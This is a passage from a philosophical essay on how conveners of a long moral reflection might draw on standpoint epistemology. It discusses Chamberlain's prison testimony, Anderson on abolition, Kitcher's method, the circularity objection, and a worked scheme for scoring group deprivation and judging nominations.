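Members of a group also disagree with each other, and some have absorbed the prejudice against them. Pearlman and Williams mention a gay man who testifies that his own desires are wicked. They advise the listener to suspend belief when members disagree and none is more credible than the others, and to do at least that when one person contradicts a consensus in the group. This is sensible, but it means deference cannot settle many of the questions that a reflection would most need to settle.

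### Chamberlain on moral epistemic privilege

In 2022, James Chamberlain and a colleague taught a ten-week philosophy course in an English men's prison. Near the end, a prisoner he calls Nick told him that nobody had offered him a boiled egg in several years in prison, and that this was a real injustice. Chamberlain believed him, and in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* (2024) he asks whether he, as a philosopher, should also have done so.

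Nick's remark was what philosophers call pure moral testimony, a moral claim that comes without reasons. (Pearlman and Williams use "pure" for cases where speaker and listener have the same non-moral information.) Many philosophers distrust such testimony. Alison Hills objects that it can give a listener moral knowledge but not moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to judge similar cases. Chamberlain admits that he doesn't understand the injustice of the eggs. But knowing without understanding is better than having neither, as Hills allows. In an example Chamberlain borrows from Karen Jones, Peter is committed to opposing racism and sexism but is bad at spotting them. When the women he lives with tell him that three male housemates are racist and sexist, he should believe them, and doing so makes him more likely to see it himself.

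Chamberlain then defends the moral epistemic privilege thesis, which holds that marginalized positions can give people some advantage in moral knowledge. His opponent, David Borman, thinks that all people are the best judges of their own interests and that everyone should therefore defer to anybody whose experience differs from theirs, which would mean the marginalized have no special advantage. Chamberlain replies that the groups in Borman's own examples all face discrimination, including Native Americans asked about the name of the Washington Redskins. This reply proves little, since someone writing on the subject would naturally choose such examples.

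His better argument is that harms interact. People in a marginalized group suffer many related harms over the years, and each can make the others worse. A missing egg that is trivial to a visitor may be humiliating to a man who has lost control over most of his life, and the visitor can't find out how humiliating by imagining a few weeks without eggs. This argument goes beyond Borman's point about interests because it explains why outsiders would misjudge some harms more than others.

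Chamberlain applies the thesis to a group of men who complain that women are unjustly taking their jobs. The men know what it is like to lose these jobs, and the women know what it is like to get jobs that many women were unjustly denied. He would trust the women, because men as a group are not marginalized and their loss is unlikely to compound other injustices. But the men could answer that this assumes what they deny. In this case, the thesis helps only someone who has already decided which group is marginalized.

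Pearlman and Williams think that marginalized people can generally give reasons for their moral claims, but Chamberlain disagrees. He points out that before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, women could feel that something was wrong without being able to say what. Women from various walks of life worked out the concept together, trusting each other's testimony from the start. Chamberlain also cites experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which people condemned odd but harmless acts, could not say why, and refused to change their minds. He takes this to show that people often can't explain their moral judgments, whether or not they are marginalized. But the experiments could also count against him, because if the acts really were harmless, Haidt's subjects may have been wrong despite their confidence, as well as unable to explain themselves.

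His practical advice is more cautious than the word "defer" suggests. Philosophers should set up long-term projects with marginalized people, begin by trusting that the injustices they report exist, and then examine those reports together. Some of that trust may prove misplaced, and there can be special reasons for doubt, for instance if Peter's housemates only ever accused men who were not white. *Moral Expertise, Marginalisation, & Deference* (Boey 2022) similarly argues against expecting adults to work out moral matters by themselves.

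Nick's testimony is good evidence that the deprivation hurts more than outsiders would guess. It also raises a question that Chamberlain, a professional philosopher, had never considered. But whether the deprivation is unjust also depends on the prison's reasons for it. Chamberlain suspects it had sensible ones, such as the difficulty of boiling eggs safely on a large scale, and the kitchen staff know more about that than Nick does. So Nick has an advantage on three of the four counts, and his verdict deserves extra weight only to the extent that it rests on those three.

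In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole want standpoint theorists to ask for inclusion instead of deference. They distinguish deference to a climate scientist, whose conclusions a layperson could reach with enough work, from deference to someone whose knowledge is in principle out of reach. They criticize the idea that privileged people can never understand certain things about oppression. It gives people who accept it an excuse not to learn, and habitual deference keeps them from developing the skill to ask critical questions. Tilton and Toole also distinguish being well placed to investigate a question from being well placed to answer it. Harding's method needs only that marginalized people have an advantage in raising and investigating questions.

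### The abolition of slavery

Scientists test hypotheses against data they did not choose. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks we can test moral beliefs against something similar. Her main example is slavery, which many intelligent people defended in good faith.

In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), an episode of the podcast Examining Ethics, Anderson holds that moral principles have to be ones that people can will together, so part of moral inquiry is finding out what others can accept. Slaveholders claimed that enslaved people were content and lived better than Northern workers, whose employers laid them off in a recession. But enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to seek owners. Northern workers also said plainly that they would not change places. Enslaved people who stayed on the plantations resisted by walking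 off without a pass, breaking tools, and killing and roasting the owner's pigs. Some wrote about what they had been through. Abolitionists organized petitions, criticized lawmakers and boycotted sugar.

The escapes were evidence about a disputed fact, and the written testimonies told readers something of what slavery was like. It is less clear that either revealed a new question, because people were already arguing about whether slavery was wrong. The years after emancipation provide a better example. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labor, and how freed people's disputes over the terms helped to shape what their societies understood freedom to be. Freed people had every reason to ask what freedom required besides a wage, whereas a planter could easily have believed that a wage was enough.

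The eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet sincerely opposed slavery, but he wanted to phase it out over decades because he feared that immediate freedom would wreck the economy and ruin the owners. Yet he demanded equal rights for women at once. Anderson concludes that he was biased, since he would accept a delay for enslaved Africans that he would not accept for white women. She also blames his method of imagining what would follow from a choice and consulting his moral response, which she calls simulated deliberation. People often regret even carefully considered decisions about their own lives, and Anderson expects them to do worse when they only imagine a choice.

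Slaveholders had further reasons not to correct themselves. They profited from the rules, had the power to impose them, and could ignore their critics with few consequences. Anderson argues that people in this position change only when others hold them to account by disrupting ordinary life through strikes, boycotts and mass refusal, which she calls contention. She says defenders of segregation were happy to sit at a table and talk forever. This is awkward for Ord's picture of the long reflection as a conversation, because if Anderson is right, the conveners have to give outsiders some means of interrupting it.

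Contention is a less reliable guide to the truth than escape, though. In one of Anderson's examples, Northern businesses pushed Southern department stores to desegregate because segregation was starting to look bad for business. This changed what the stores did, but not necessarily what their managers believed, and people with a bad cause can also organize a boycott. Resistance alone also can't explain when opinion changed. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown traces the British antislavery campaign of the late 1780s to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created new political and moral values, but enslaved people had been resisting long before that. Some groups, such as animals, small children and future generations, cannot organize at all, yet many countries have laws to protect them, so arguments made by other people must sometimes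 work.

### Kitcher's method

Philip Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) also draws on abolition, the widening of women's opportunities, and the acceptance of same-sex love. Like Anderson, Kitcher is a pragmatist who follows John Dewey, and he sees moral progress as solving problems instead of approaching an ideal. In his view, moral inquiry begins when someone complains about how things are. The complaint is justified if it would win support in an ideal conversation where everyone affected took part, used the best available information, and tried to find an outcome they could all live with. Kitcher thinks societies have been slow to progress partly because they kept some people out of the conversation, so he wants societies to look for complaints systematically.

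This method needs no prior list of marginalized groups. Men who lost jobs to women can complain, and so can the women, and the participants in the conversation have to work out who is right. The method also offers a standard for judging answers, which Harding's advice about where to start inquiry does not.

But Kitcher's method requires somebody to complain first. Kitcher recognizes this difficulty and treats false consciousness as a problem separate from exclusion. Harding's approach is stronger here, because a researcher can question the division of care work even if the women who do it have no complaint. Conveners can combine the two methods fairly easily. They can collect complaints from anyone, and also examine the lives of people on the starting list to find arrangements that nobody has complained about.

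### What "less distorted" can mean

Harding says her method gives less distorted accounts. In biology, a less distorted account is one that is closer to how organisms are, but in ethics, what counts as less distorted depends on what moral claims are about.

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. For a realist, a moral view is distorted if people hold it because of something unconnected with its truth. A slaveholder's income would have led him to defend slavery whether it was right or wrong, so his sincerity is poor evidence that it was right. Hearing from people with the opposite interest removes some of the distortion. Their interests can mislead them too, so a realist has no reason to replace one group's verdicts with another's.

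Anti-realists deny that such independent truths exist, but they can still call one moral view more distorted than another. An attitude may depend on a factual mistake, like the belief that enslaved people were content. It may also conflict with a person's other attitudes, as Condorcet's patience over slavery conflicted with his impatience over women's rights. Expressivists think that people use moral talk to try to agree with others about how to act or what to value, so for them, an agreement that leaves out the people it burdens fails to serve that purpose.

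Realists and anti-realists would disagree about a case in which everyone, including the enslaved, accepted slavery with full information and consistent attitudes. A realist can say that they would all be wrong. Most anti-realists would have to say that nobody could be in that position, or that it would show something about their attitudes, not ours. No procedure can settle this disagreement, but both sides have reason to welcome the same corrections.

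Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, raises the problem that it would be circular to call a method good because it led to abolition, and then to call abolition progress because people now approve of it. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she answers it by judging how the change came about. If a society changed its norms by learning, for instance by reducing bias or trying out new ways of living, there is reason to think the change was an improvement. In the podcast she compares this with double-blind trials, which make a result more reliable without guaranteeing it. A realist and an anti-realist could both accept this approach, though they would still have to agree on which influences count as biases.

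### A test of scope

Before using Harding's method on a moral question, conveners should try to name four things:

1. a social hierarchy that the answer depends on or would alter
2. the people who gain if the usual assumptions go unquestioned
3. people on the losing side who can speak for themselves
4. something those people might reveal that would change the answer

If they can name all four, the method applies. If they can name them for only part of the question, they should use the method on that part. The fourth item matters most, because without it the inquiry may be fairer but won't produce a better answer.

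The conveners may also fail to see a hierarchy they benefit from. Condorcet, for example, could have classed the timetable of emancipation as a matter of economics. So people from outside the conveners' circle should also apply the test, and a complaint from anyone should be enough to reopen a negative result.

**Dividing the wealth of automation.** The hierarchy here is between those who own the machines and those who live by their labor, and the experts who usually answer this question are probably closer in social position to the owners. Conveners can talk to people who have lost their jobs and to people who have long lived without paid work because of disability or caring duties. Long-term claimants might report that the inspections attached to a payment are more degrading than poverty itself. Two schemes that pay the same amount would then differ morally, and a debate only about how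 much each person receives would miss the difference. The method can show how each scheme would affect the people living under it, though it won't decide whether wealth should be distributed equally, by need or by contribution. A society can also try more than one scheme.

**Rights over care and labor.** These questions are close to Dorothy Smith's example and pass the test easily. Those who receive care without giving it gain from treating the work as natural. A carer might point out that a right to be cared for at home means little unless somebody has a duty to come at night, and that the duty usually falls on a daughter. People who need care are also marginalized, and they may want things that carers don't want to give. The test can reveal such a conflict, but settling it requires separate rules.

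**How many people should exist.** On the total view in population ethics, adding happy people makes the world better, so a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, flourishing one. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. The case against using Harding's method here is that the people most affected may never exist, so no one can start from their lives or ask them anything. Being poor or disabled also does not seem to help anyone choose between the two views.

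The case for using the method is that the total view depends on which lives are worth living, and comfortable people judge that poorly. Chamberlain, following Borman, cites evidence that people who don't know anyone with Down syndrome typically underestimate how good life with it can be. Such errors can dominate the result. Suppose one world has a billion people at a welfare level of 80, and another has 100 billion at a level of 1, where zero marks a life just short of being worth living. The total view ranks the larger world higher, at 100 billion against 80 billion. But the larger world's true total is minus 100 billion if observers have rated its people two points too high, and 300 billion if they have rated them two points too low. Population policies also work through pregnancies, so women can describe the burdens a target would place on them. The method can therefore correct the welfare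 estimates and the account of these burdens, but it gives little help in choosing between the total view and its rivals.

**How to aggregate welfare.** Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare. Others give extra weight to the worst off, or deny that small benefits to many people can ever outweigh a grave harm to one. Social hierarchy doesn't seem to bear on this question of principle. Poor people may favor extra weight for the worst off, but they would gain from it, just as rich people might gain from a simple sum. Borman suggests that elderly people are best placed to judge whether a young person's death is much worse than an elderly person's. But the young have an equal stake in the answer, and it is hard to see what old age reveals about how to compare the two deaths.

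But people rarely apply such principles neutrally. Condorcet was in effect weighing the owners' fortunes against decades of other people's freedom, and he gave the owners a weight that he did not give to husbands. Harms can also interact, as Chamberlain points out. If two deprivations each reduce a prisoner's welfare by 5 units alone but by 15 together, anyone who assesses them separately and adds the results will get 10. Prisoners are well placed to notice that error, but it concerns one person's life, and correcting it leaves open how to weigh his losses against other people's gains. A defender of Harding could add that almost everyone who has written on that question is an academic, so their agreement on any part of it is weak evidence. This is a good reason to include a wider range of people, but it comes from the diversity thesis and does not favor the margins in particular.

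## Deciding whose lives to start from

Once a question has passed the test of scope, the conveners need a list of the groups whose lives they will start from, and people will dispute it. In Chamberlain's example, the men who say women are unjustly taking their jobs believe that they themselves are the ones losing out. Conveners who leave these men off the list need a reason to think women are the marginalized group. They can't take that reason from the women's lives, because they are still deciding whether to start there.

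Critics have raised this objection to standpoint theory since at least the early 1980s. The answers to it are good when somebody has already noticed a group's disadvantage, but much weaker when nobody has.

### The circularity objection

The philosopher Helen Longino stated the objection in 1993, in a passage that Cormick quotes. If better knowledge depends on the right standpoint, people need a social theory to identify which social location provides it. But they also need a standpoint to justify that theory, and Longino asked which standpoint that is and how anyone could identify it.

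Spelled out, the argument is:

1. People can justify claims about society only from some standpoint.
2. "This group is marginalized, and its position reveals more than others" is a claim about society.
3. So people can justify that claim only from some standpoint.
4. If they use the group's own standpoint, they argue in a circle. If they use another, they have to justify relying on that one, and the problem returns.

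The history of Marxism shows how such a circle can do damage. Harding notes that traditional Marxists thought only industrial workers were ideally placed to understand the economy, and that the work of peasants, slaves and women gave a worse starting point. They thought this because their theory put industrial wage labor at the center of the economy. Someone who then studied the economy only from factory workers' lives would have had little chance to discover that the theory undervalued housework.

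The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh had framed the problem as a dilemma in 1982, also in criticizing Marx. Marx must have concluded from some point of view that the workers' view of capitalism is the true one. If he reached that conclusion from the workers' own point of view, his reasoning was circular. If he could see what capitalism was like without their view, he didn't need it. The second half of the dilemma is the bigger problem for conveners, because if they can work out from official statistics who is oppressed and how, it is unclear what they still have to learn from the oppressed.

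One way out is to exempt the choice of standpoint from the general rule. Cormick finds this move in the work of the Marxist Michael Löwy, who held that nobody can settle disputes about society on neutral ground, but also that the workers' standpoint is more reliable than the owners'. Löwy relied on the argument from incentives, that workers need the truth while owners benefit from illusions. But the two sides also dispute whether workers are oppressed. A follower of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick might say that private property makes society so much richer that even people without any are better off. Economic evidence could help settle this, but Löwy has already denied that anyone can use it neutrally.

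Harding knew of this difficulty. She recommends that researchers place their projects in the most favorable historical locations, but admits in a note that this makes researchers sound as if they stood outside history and could tell which locations those are. She says they can't, so they have to study themselves as well. But self-study can't help the conveners make their starting list, because it also has to start from marginalized lives, and they need at least a provisional list before they can begin it.

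Harding says to draw the list from all the lives that a society's "operative systems of social stratification" marginalize in different ways. This avoids the Marxists' mistake of looking for a single best group, but the conveners still have to know which systems operate. She names race, ethnicity, class, gender and sexuality, and leaves room for others. A list covering these five will be easy to defend in many countries today, but the objection has most force against the choice of any others.

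Harding also does not quite assert the first step of the argument. She says that all knowledge is socially situated and that the right starting point is necessary for *maximizing* objectivity. Someone could accept both claims and still think that people can find out who is poor, or who can't vote, before reaching any standpoint. The more promising replies to the objection rely on such knowledge.

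### Accepting the circle

Natalie Ashton accepts the argument but denies that it harms standpoint theory. In *Relativising Epistemic Advantage*, she argues that standpoint theory is a form of relativism about justification. On this view, a belief is justified only relative to a system of standards, and there are several such systems with no neutral way to rank them. It does not follow that all systems are equally good, because judging them equal would also require the neutral view that relativists say nobody has. A standpoint theorist can therefore still say that marginalized positions offer a better view of oppression, provided she admits that this ranking also depends on her own standpoint.

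Harding had resisted the relativist label, partly because dominant groups use relativism to dismiss criticism. They grant that a complaint is valid for the people who make it, then carry on as before. Ashton answers that if every claim is relative, the claims of dominant groups are relative too, so nobody can use relativity to discount only one side. In later work, Ashton maintains that some relativism is essential to standpoint theory, so the theory is not the "third way" between absolute objectivity and relativism that its proponents have sometimes called it.

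This position seems consistent, but it gives conveners very little to say to someone who objects to the list. Suppose a landowner asks why the list includes tenants and not landowners. The conveners would have to answer that their choice is justified relative to a standpoint he does not share, and he could defend a list of landowners in the same way. In *Non-Ideal Epistemology in a Social World*, Saint-Croix (2018) argues that dominant standpoints in general could support themselves with similar circular arguments, leaving no way to tell the good circle from the bad one. She adds, in a later remark quoted by Cormick, that circular justifications won't do much to persuade people in power to change. Ashton herself is unsure whether her account of how a merely relative advantage can help against oppression will satisfy standpoint theorists.

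A long reflection especially needs reasons that outsiders can accept. People with opposed views of the future are unlikely to agree to investigate first, as MacAskill hoped they would, if only one side can see why the investigation starts where it does.

### Standpoints as expertise

Saint-Croix's own solution, in *Privilege and Position* (2020), is what she describes as a minimal version of standpoint epistemology. She gives up the idea that there is a correct standpoint on society as a whole, and compares a standpoint to a mechanic's expertise. A mechanic and a driver hear the same rattle, but the mechanic draws a conclusion from it that the driver would not. Similarly, someone who has reached the standpoint of Muslim women in the United States may have learned that a certain look is a sign of subtle prejudice. On this account, the advantage of a standpoint is knowing what a piece of evidence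 supports, and it covers only some subjects.

In her account, the regress does not start, because nobody has to find the one position from which to judge all the others. She uses social theory mainly to explain why people ignore what certain groups know, and no longer needs it to prove that one group sees reality most truly.

Conveners would then ask who has expertise on a given question, as a driver asks who can diagnose a strange noise. But they would still have to recognize the experts. People who can't follow an expert's reasoning usually look at the expert's record. A driver, for example, can tell whether the car runs after the repair. Saint-Croix raises the worry that this may not work for standpoints. If only the women can read the look, nobody else can check whether they read it correctly. She doesn't think the problem is that bad, and in many cases it plainly isn't. If women say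 a manager is prejudiced, for instance, an outsider can later compare his hiring decisions with his colleagues'.

### Learning from past cases

Cormick's reply to Parekh also relies on track records. It takes three steps.

1. Begin with something about society that people can know without adopting the standpoint under test. His example is that racism exists.
2. Find out which kinds of inquirer, or which mixtures of them, noticed it in the past.
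3. Use the same kinds of inquirer to guide future research.

People test a clock in much the same way. They check it against another source a few times, then rely on it alone. The test isn't circular, because the clock isn't used to check itself, and people still need the clock for times when they have no other source. In Cormick's version, a standpoint justifies only decisions about how to organize future research, which suits Harding's advice well.

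Cormick's evidence is Sommers's mock jury experiment, as reported by the philosopher José Medina. According to Medina, White jurors in the mixed juries raised the issue of racism even more often than the Black jurors did. Like the experiment's other results, this supports using mixed groups, not starting from marginalized people's lives in particular. Cormick himself says that going from a few artificial experiments to a general claim is a big step.

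History may offer conveners a closer match. For much of the nineteenth century, English law gave a husband his wife's earnings. The writer Caroline Norton, whose estranged husband could claim what she was paid for her books, was among those who attacked the law at the time. Almost nobody would defend it now. Conveners who share that judgment can infer that people whose legal position depends on somebody else may notice problems that others miss. They could then look at migrants whose visas tie them to a single employer. They would be assuming only that these migrants' position resembles one that proved revealing before, not that the migrants are oppressed.

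This method takes some facts about society for granted, so someone might complain that it is not critical enough. Cormick answers that inquirers have to treat some knowledge as unproblematic, because otherwise they can't offer anybody a reason to adopt one standpoint over another. He suggests that they could, if necessary, fall back on cases of knowledge that everybody recognizes.

This answers Parekh, but several gaps remain. Moral inquiry has fewer agreed cases than the study of racism. Slavery and the property rights of married women are two, but most of the questions facing a long reflection have no past verdict that everyone accepts. Ashton, in *Evidence, Relativism and Progress in Feminist Standpoint Theory*, lists choosing a standard of progress as one difficulty for anyone who says that oppressed people help science to advance. This difficulty is greater in ethics, since people who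 disagree about what is right will often disagree about which changes were improvements.

A group that is sensitive to injustice may also complain about many harmless practices. Suppose historians agree that 20 out of 100 old practices were unjust and the other 80 were harmless. The weavers of the time complained about 18 of the unjust practices and 8 of the harmless ones. The miners complained about 19 of the unjust practices and 60 of the harmless ones. The miners were slightly more sensitive, but following up their complaints would have taken 79 investigations to find 19 injustices, compared with 26 investigations to find 18 for the weavers. If inquirers treat the complaints only as questions, the extra 53 investigations take time and money but do no other harm, and finding one more injustice may be worth it. If they treated the miners' complaints as verdicts, they would condemn 60 harmless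 practices.

The conveners also have to decide what counts as a similar position. Married women in 1850 resemble tied migrants in one respect and children, prisoners, apprentices or adults under guardianship in others. To decide which resemblance matters, the conveners need some theory of why the wives could see the problem, so Longino's objection still applies to a small extent.

The most serious gap is that the record favors people who eventually won. We know that Norton was right because the law changed and opinion followed. A group that complained for two centuries without persuading anyone has no agreed successes. Conveners who look only at the past will therefore tend to choose groups like those society has already heard, and will be slow to find a group with a new kind of disadvantage.

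### Young's five faces of oppression

Conveners can also ask directly what makes a group marginalized. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political theorist Iris Marion Young described five forms, or "faces", of oppression:

- exploitation, in which others regularly benefit from a group's labor at its expense
- marginalization, in which the labor market has no use for people (a narrower sense than Harding's)
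- powerlessness, in which people take orders and rarely give them
- cultural imperialism, in which a dominant group treats its own experience as the norm and everyone else as deviant or invisible
- violence, in which people have to fear attack simply because they belong to the group

In Young's view, any one of these is enough to make a group oppressed, and none is more fundamental than the others. She thought, for example, that gay men suffer cultural imperialism and violence but are not exploited as gay men, while old people suffer marginalization and cultural imperialism. Conveners who selected people only by income would miss many gay men. Using Young's criteria, they would find these men and have a first idea of what to ask.

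However, the criteria may be too broad to help the conveners decide where to begin. Young's category of powerlessness covers most people without professional jobs, so a list of everyone who meets at least one condition could include most of the population.

She drew her list from what social movements in the United States since the 1960s had meant by oppression. That is a sensible source, but these movements were formed by groups that had managed to organize and make themselves heard. She could easily have missed a form of oppression whose victims had no movement, for the same reason that someone using Cormick's method would miss it.

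### Scoring deprivation

Economists who measure poverty have a similar problem, because people can be poor in several ways at once. Sabina Alkire and James Foster proposed a solution in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011). Analysts choose dimensions, such as schooling or nutrition, and decide what counts as deprivation in each, for example that no one in a household has finished six years of school. They give each dimension a weight, add up the weights of each person's deprivations, and count anyone whose total reaches a set level as poor. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes with a research group at Oxford, uses this method. It weights health, education and living standards equally, and counts people as poor if their deprivations carry at least a third of the total weight.

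Conveners could adapt the method to groups. Suppose they survey four groups, P, Q, R and S, and score each by the share of its members who suffer income deprivation, political exclusion and violence. They then take a weighted average. If income has a weight of 0.6 and the other two dimensions have 0.2 each, P scores

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62.

The table gives the results for three sets of weights, in the order income, politics, violence.

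| Group | Income | Politics | Violence | Equal weights | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Q ranks first with equal weights, but P ranks first if income gets the most weight. Conveners could argue about the weights indefinitely, because deciding how much poverty matters compared with political exclusion requires the kind of social and moral theory that the objection is about. But they don't need a ranking if they admit every group that scores at least 0.4. P, Q and R are then on the list under all three sets of weights, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree on the list.

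A threshold also fits Harding's view better than a ranking. She wants an inquiry to start from several kinds of marginalized life, and she points out that people disagree about how to rank disadvantage. Many feminists had assumed that women are worse off than their brothers. African-American and Latina writers replied that in the United States a poor Black or Latino man is in many important respects no better off than his sister.

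The conveners can work out how far the agreement extends. R scores 0.5 whatever the weights. P falls below 0.4 only if the weight on political exclusion is more than four times the weight on income. Q falls below 0.4 only if the weight on income is more than the weight on violence plus four times the weight on political exclusion. S can never be included, because an average can't exceed its highest part, which for S is 0.3. Few people would defend weights lopsided enough to exclude P or Q, so the choice of weights matters little in this example.

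The threshold matters more. At 0.45, Q drops out when income has the most weight, and P drops out when politics does. At 0.2, all four groups are included. Averages can also hide a severe deprivation. A group with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 averages only 0.37 with equal weights, although nine in ten of its members are poor. Young would count it as oppressed. Conveners can borrow her rule and admit any group with a very high score on a single dimension, whatever its average.

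### A deprivation that nobody measured

Now suppose that the members of S speak a language that no court, school or clinic in the country uses. Most of them earn enough, can vote and live on safe streets. But nine in ten have signed a contract or agreed to an operation without being able to read the form. The conveners never thought to measure this, because they all speak the official language. Their interviewers used it too, so they talked mainly to the members of S who have the least trouble with it.

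No change to the weights will help, since all the weights apply to columns in which S does well. Somebody has to think of adding another column. If a fourth column covers language, S scores 0.9 in it and all four columns are weighted equally, S rises to exactly 0.4 and gets onto the list. But if the members of P and R have no problem with language, both groups fall to 0.375 and off the list, though nothing in their lives has improved. Conveners who use averages should therefore let a new dimension add groups but never remove any.

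Here the circularity objection still holds. To choose the columns, the conveners need an idea of what kinds of disadvantage exist, which they form from their own social location. The people who could correct it are not yet on the list. Cormick's reply won't help S unless the conveners remember a similar case and see the resemblance. Young's criteria might help, since treating one language as the only normal one is a form of cultural imperialism, but the conveners would have to recognize it in a practice that looks to them like ordinary paperwork.

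Still, the problem is smaller than the one Longino described. The conveners can identify P, Q and R from facts that people with very different politics could check, without first adopting anyone's standpoint. The three groups' standpoints are still needed, contrary to what Parekh's dilemma would suggest, because a survey can establish that 80 percent of P are poor without revealing what they would ask about the rules that keep them poor.

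### Choosing by experience

The scoring example gives another reason to choose people by their experience, as Cardiff University's post recommended, and not just by their group. R's three scores of 0.5 could mean that half its members suffer all three deprivations and the other half none, or that every member suffers one or two. Group averages can't distinguish these cases, but Alkire and Foster's method can, because it counts each person's deprivations. Conveners with data on individuals could look for people in any group who suffer all three.

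They would lose something if they dropped groups altogether. The post acknowledges that two members of a minority may have similar incentives to understand discrimination even if their experiences have been quite different. In the comments, one of the post's authors also mentions wrongs that consist in a comparison between groups, which one person's experience may not reveal. For example, a woman whose employer pays her less than the men who do the same job could sincerely tell an interviewer that nobody has discriminated against her, because she has never seen the men's pay slips. Only the pay figures for women and men as groups would show the difference.

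Choosing by experience doesn't solve the problem of S either. A questionnaire has to list the experiences that count, and a member of S may answer no to every question about poverty, voting and assault. An open question, such as "What has happened to you that I wouldn't have thought to ask about?", gives her a better chance of being chosen. But the conveners first have to find her and talk to her in a language she speaks.

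### How far nominations help

The conveners could also let anyone propose a group they belong to and say what its members know that others don't. S could then get onto the list even if the conveners hadn't thought of language.

How well this works depends on how a group is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* distinguishes groups defined objectively, by their members' position in a social structure, from groups defined subjectively, by whom people identify with. Someone can belong to an objectively defined group without realizing what her membership means. The encyclopedia cites research on women who could see that women in general were disadvantaged but found it hard to recognize that they were too. Such people won't nominate themselves. If every member of S considers the unread forms a private embarrassment, the conveners will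 hear nothing from S.

Outsiders should therefore be able to make nominations too. According to the encyclopedia, facts about an objectively defined group are open to everyone, so a nurse who has watched dozens of patients sign forms they couldn't read can describe the pattern. Harding thinks standpoint theory itself depends on such contacts. Some marginalized people must be able to get the attention of those at the center, and some people at the center must know marginalized lives well enough to think from them. In a society without these contacts, an open call for nominations would probably bring in only groups that were already well known.

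Conveners can improve the odds for S by announcing the call in every language spoken in the country, accepting spoken nominations, and protecting the names of people who would be in danger if they came forward, such as workers without papers. They can also pay people who work across social boundaries, like nurses, interpreters and union organizers, to look for groups that nobody has mentioned. But if S's members don't see the pattern and no outsider is close enough to see it for them, the objection stands, and the conveners can only reopen the list later.

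### Who judges the nominations

An open call will also attract groups that are not marginalized. A landlords' association may nominate itself, so the conveners need some way to respond.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what a complete standpoint theory has to specify, and the conveners could use the list as a nomination form. It would ask:

- which social position the nomination concerns
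- which questions people in that position know more about
- what it is about the position that teaches them, such as a job or a legal status
- why that should produce better knowledge
- in what way the knowledge is better, for instance more accurate or closer to root causes
- whose knowledge it is better than
- whether people outside the position can acquire it

The landlords could fill this in quite well, since they do know more than tenants about the cost of new boilers. But they can't easily show that others ignore them, as they have probably met the housing minister several times. The form therefore also needs a question about how often governments and researchers have consulted the group before.

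Somebody still has to read the forms, and if the conveners do it, S has to convince the people who overlooked it. Saint-Croix describes a similar problem with what she calls opportunistic inclusivity, the policy of including people from a standpoint only when one believes their testimony is relevant and not available elsewhere. Inquirers who can't see why the testimony is relevant will never ask for it. She prefers to keep people from the standpoint in the inquiry throughout.

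The groups already on the list might be better judges, since they know what it is like to go unheard. But each new entry would reduce their share of the time and money, and the traditional Marxists' view of peasants and housewives shows that people who champion one oppressed group can dismiss others. Citizens chosen by lot wouldn't have that conflict of interest, but most would speak the official language and might find S's complaint as minor as the conveners would. A panel that mixes all these people seems best, for the reasons that favor diverse groups in general, though its members would still come from the society whose blind spots are the problem.

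It therefore makes sense to give the judges less to decide. A place on the list entitles a group to have its questions considered, but nobody has to believe its answers. Listing a group that has nothing to reveal therefore does much less harm than leaving out one that does. Suppose that missing a real problem is 200 times as bad as spending the effort to examine a nomination. Any nomination with more than a 1 in 200 chance of revealing such a problem is then worth examining. The ratio is invented, but people about to make irreversible choices have good reason to treat a missed problem as very harmful. Even a judge who thought S's complaint was probably trivial should let it through.

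Because the bar is so low, the constraint is time. If 200 groups pass and the conveners can study only 40 a year, a panel that set the order alone would always put the groups it considers unimportant last. The conveners could instead fill half of each year's places by lot and let the panel fill the other half with urgent cases. Drawing lots requires no theory of society, and every group would be studied within five years.

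The panel would keep some power, because well-funded organizations could send in the same nomination under fifty names, and someone has to merge the duplicates without merging groups that differ. The conveners should publish each refusal with its reasons and let a panel with different members review it. A group refused both times can still submit a complaint, as anyone can, but it loses the conveners' commitment to study its members' lives even where they have no complaint.

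Under these rules, the conveners would hear both the men who say that women are taking their jobs and the women themselves. They could compare both accounts with the employers' hiring and pay records before deciding which lives to keep using as starting points.

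## Turning those lives into questions and examining the inquirers

A starting list identifies whom the conveners should visit but not what they should ask. If unpaid carers are on it, they will have plenty of complaints about money, tiredness and relatives who never call, but none of these is yet a question anyone could research. Dorothy Smith's work on care, which Harding uses as her main illustration, shows how to turn such complaints into research questions.

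### From a day's work to a question

In Harding's account of Smith's example, researchers start with women's work caring for bodies, ask who gave women this work and what it frees other people to do, and end by studying the economy, the state and the schools. The subject of the research shifts from women to men and then to institutions. Researchers who stop at the first step may conclude that women are altruistic by nature.

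A carer can usually provide the starting point of an inquiry but not its conclusions. A mother knows she has to be at the school gate at three, but she can't tell from this alone that the people who set the school day assumed somebody would be free then, or that employers and tax officials planned around the same assumption. An inquiry that starts with carers may therefore spend most of its time with officials.

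When Smith wrote about this in 1974, she was looking for a sociology that begins in women's own situation. Adrienne Munro also recounts Smith's idea of a "bifurcated consciousness", which women develop because they have to operate both in the household and in a public world that men have organized. Someone who moves between the two every day can notice where they don't fit together, and these mismatches are good places to look for questions.

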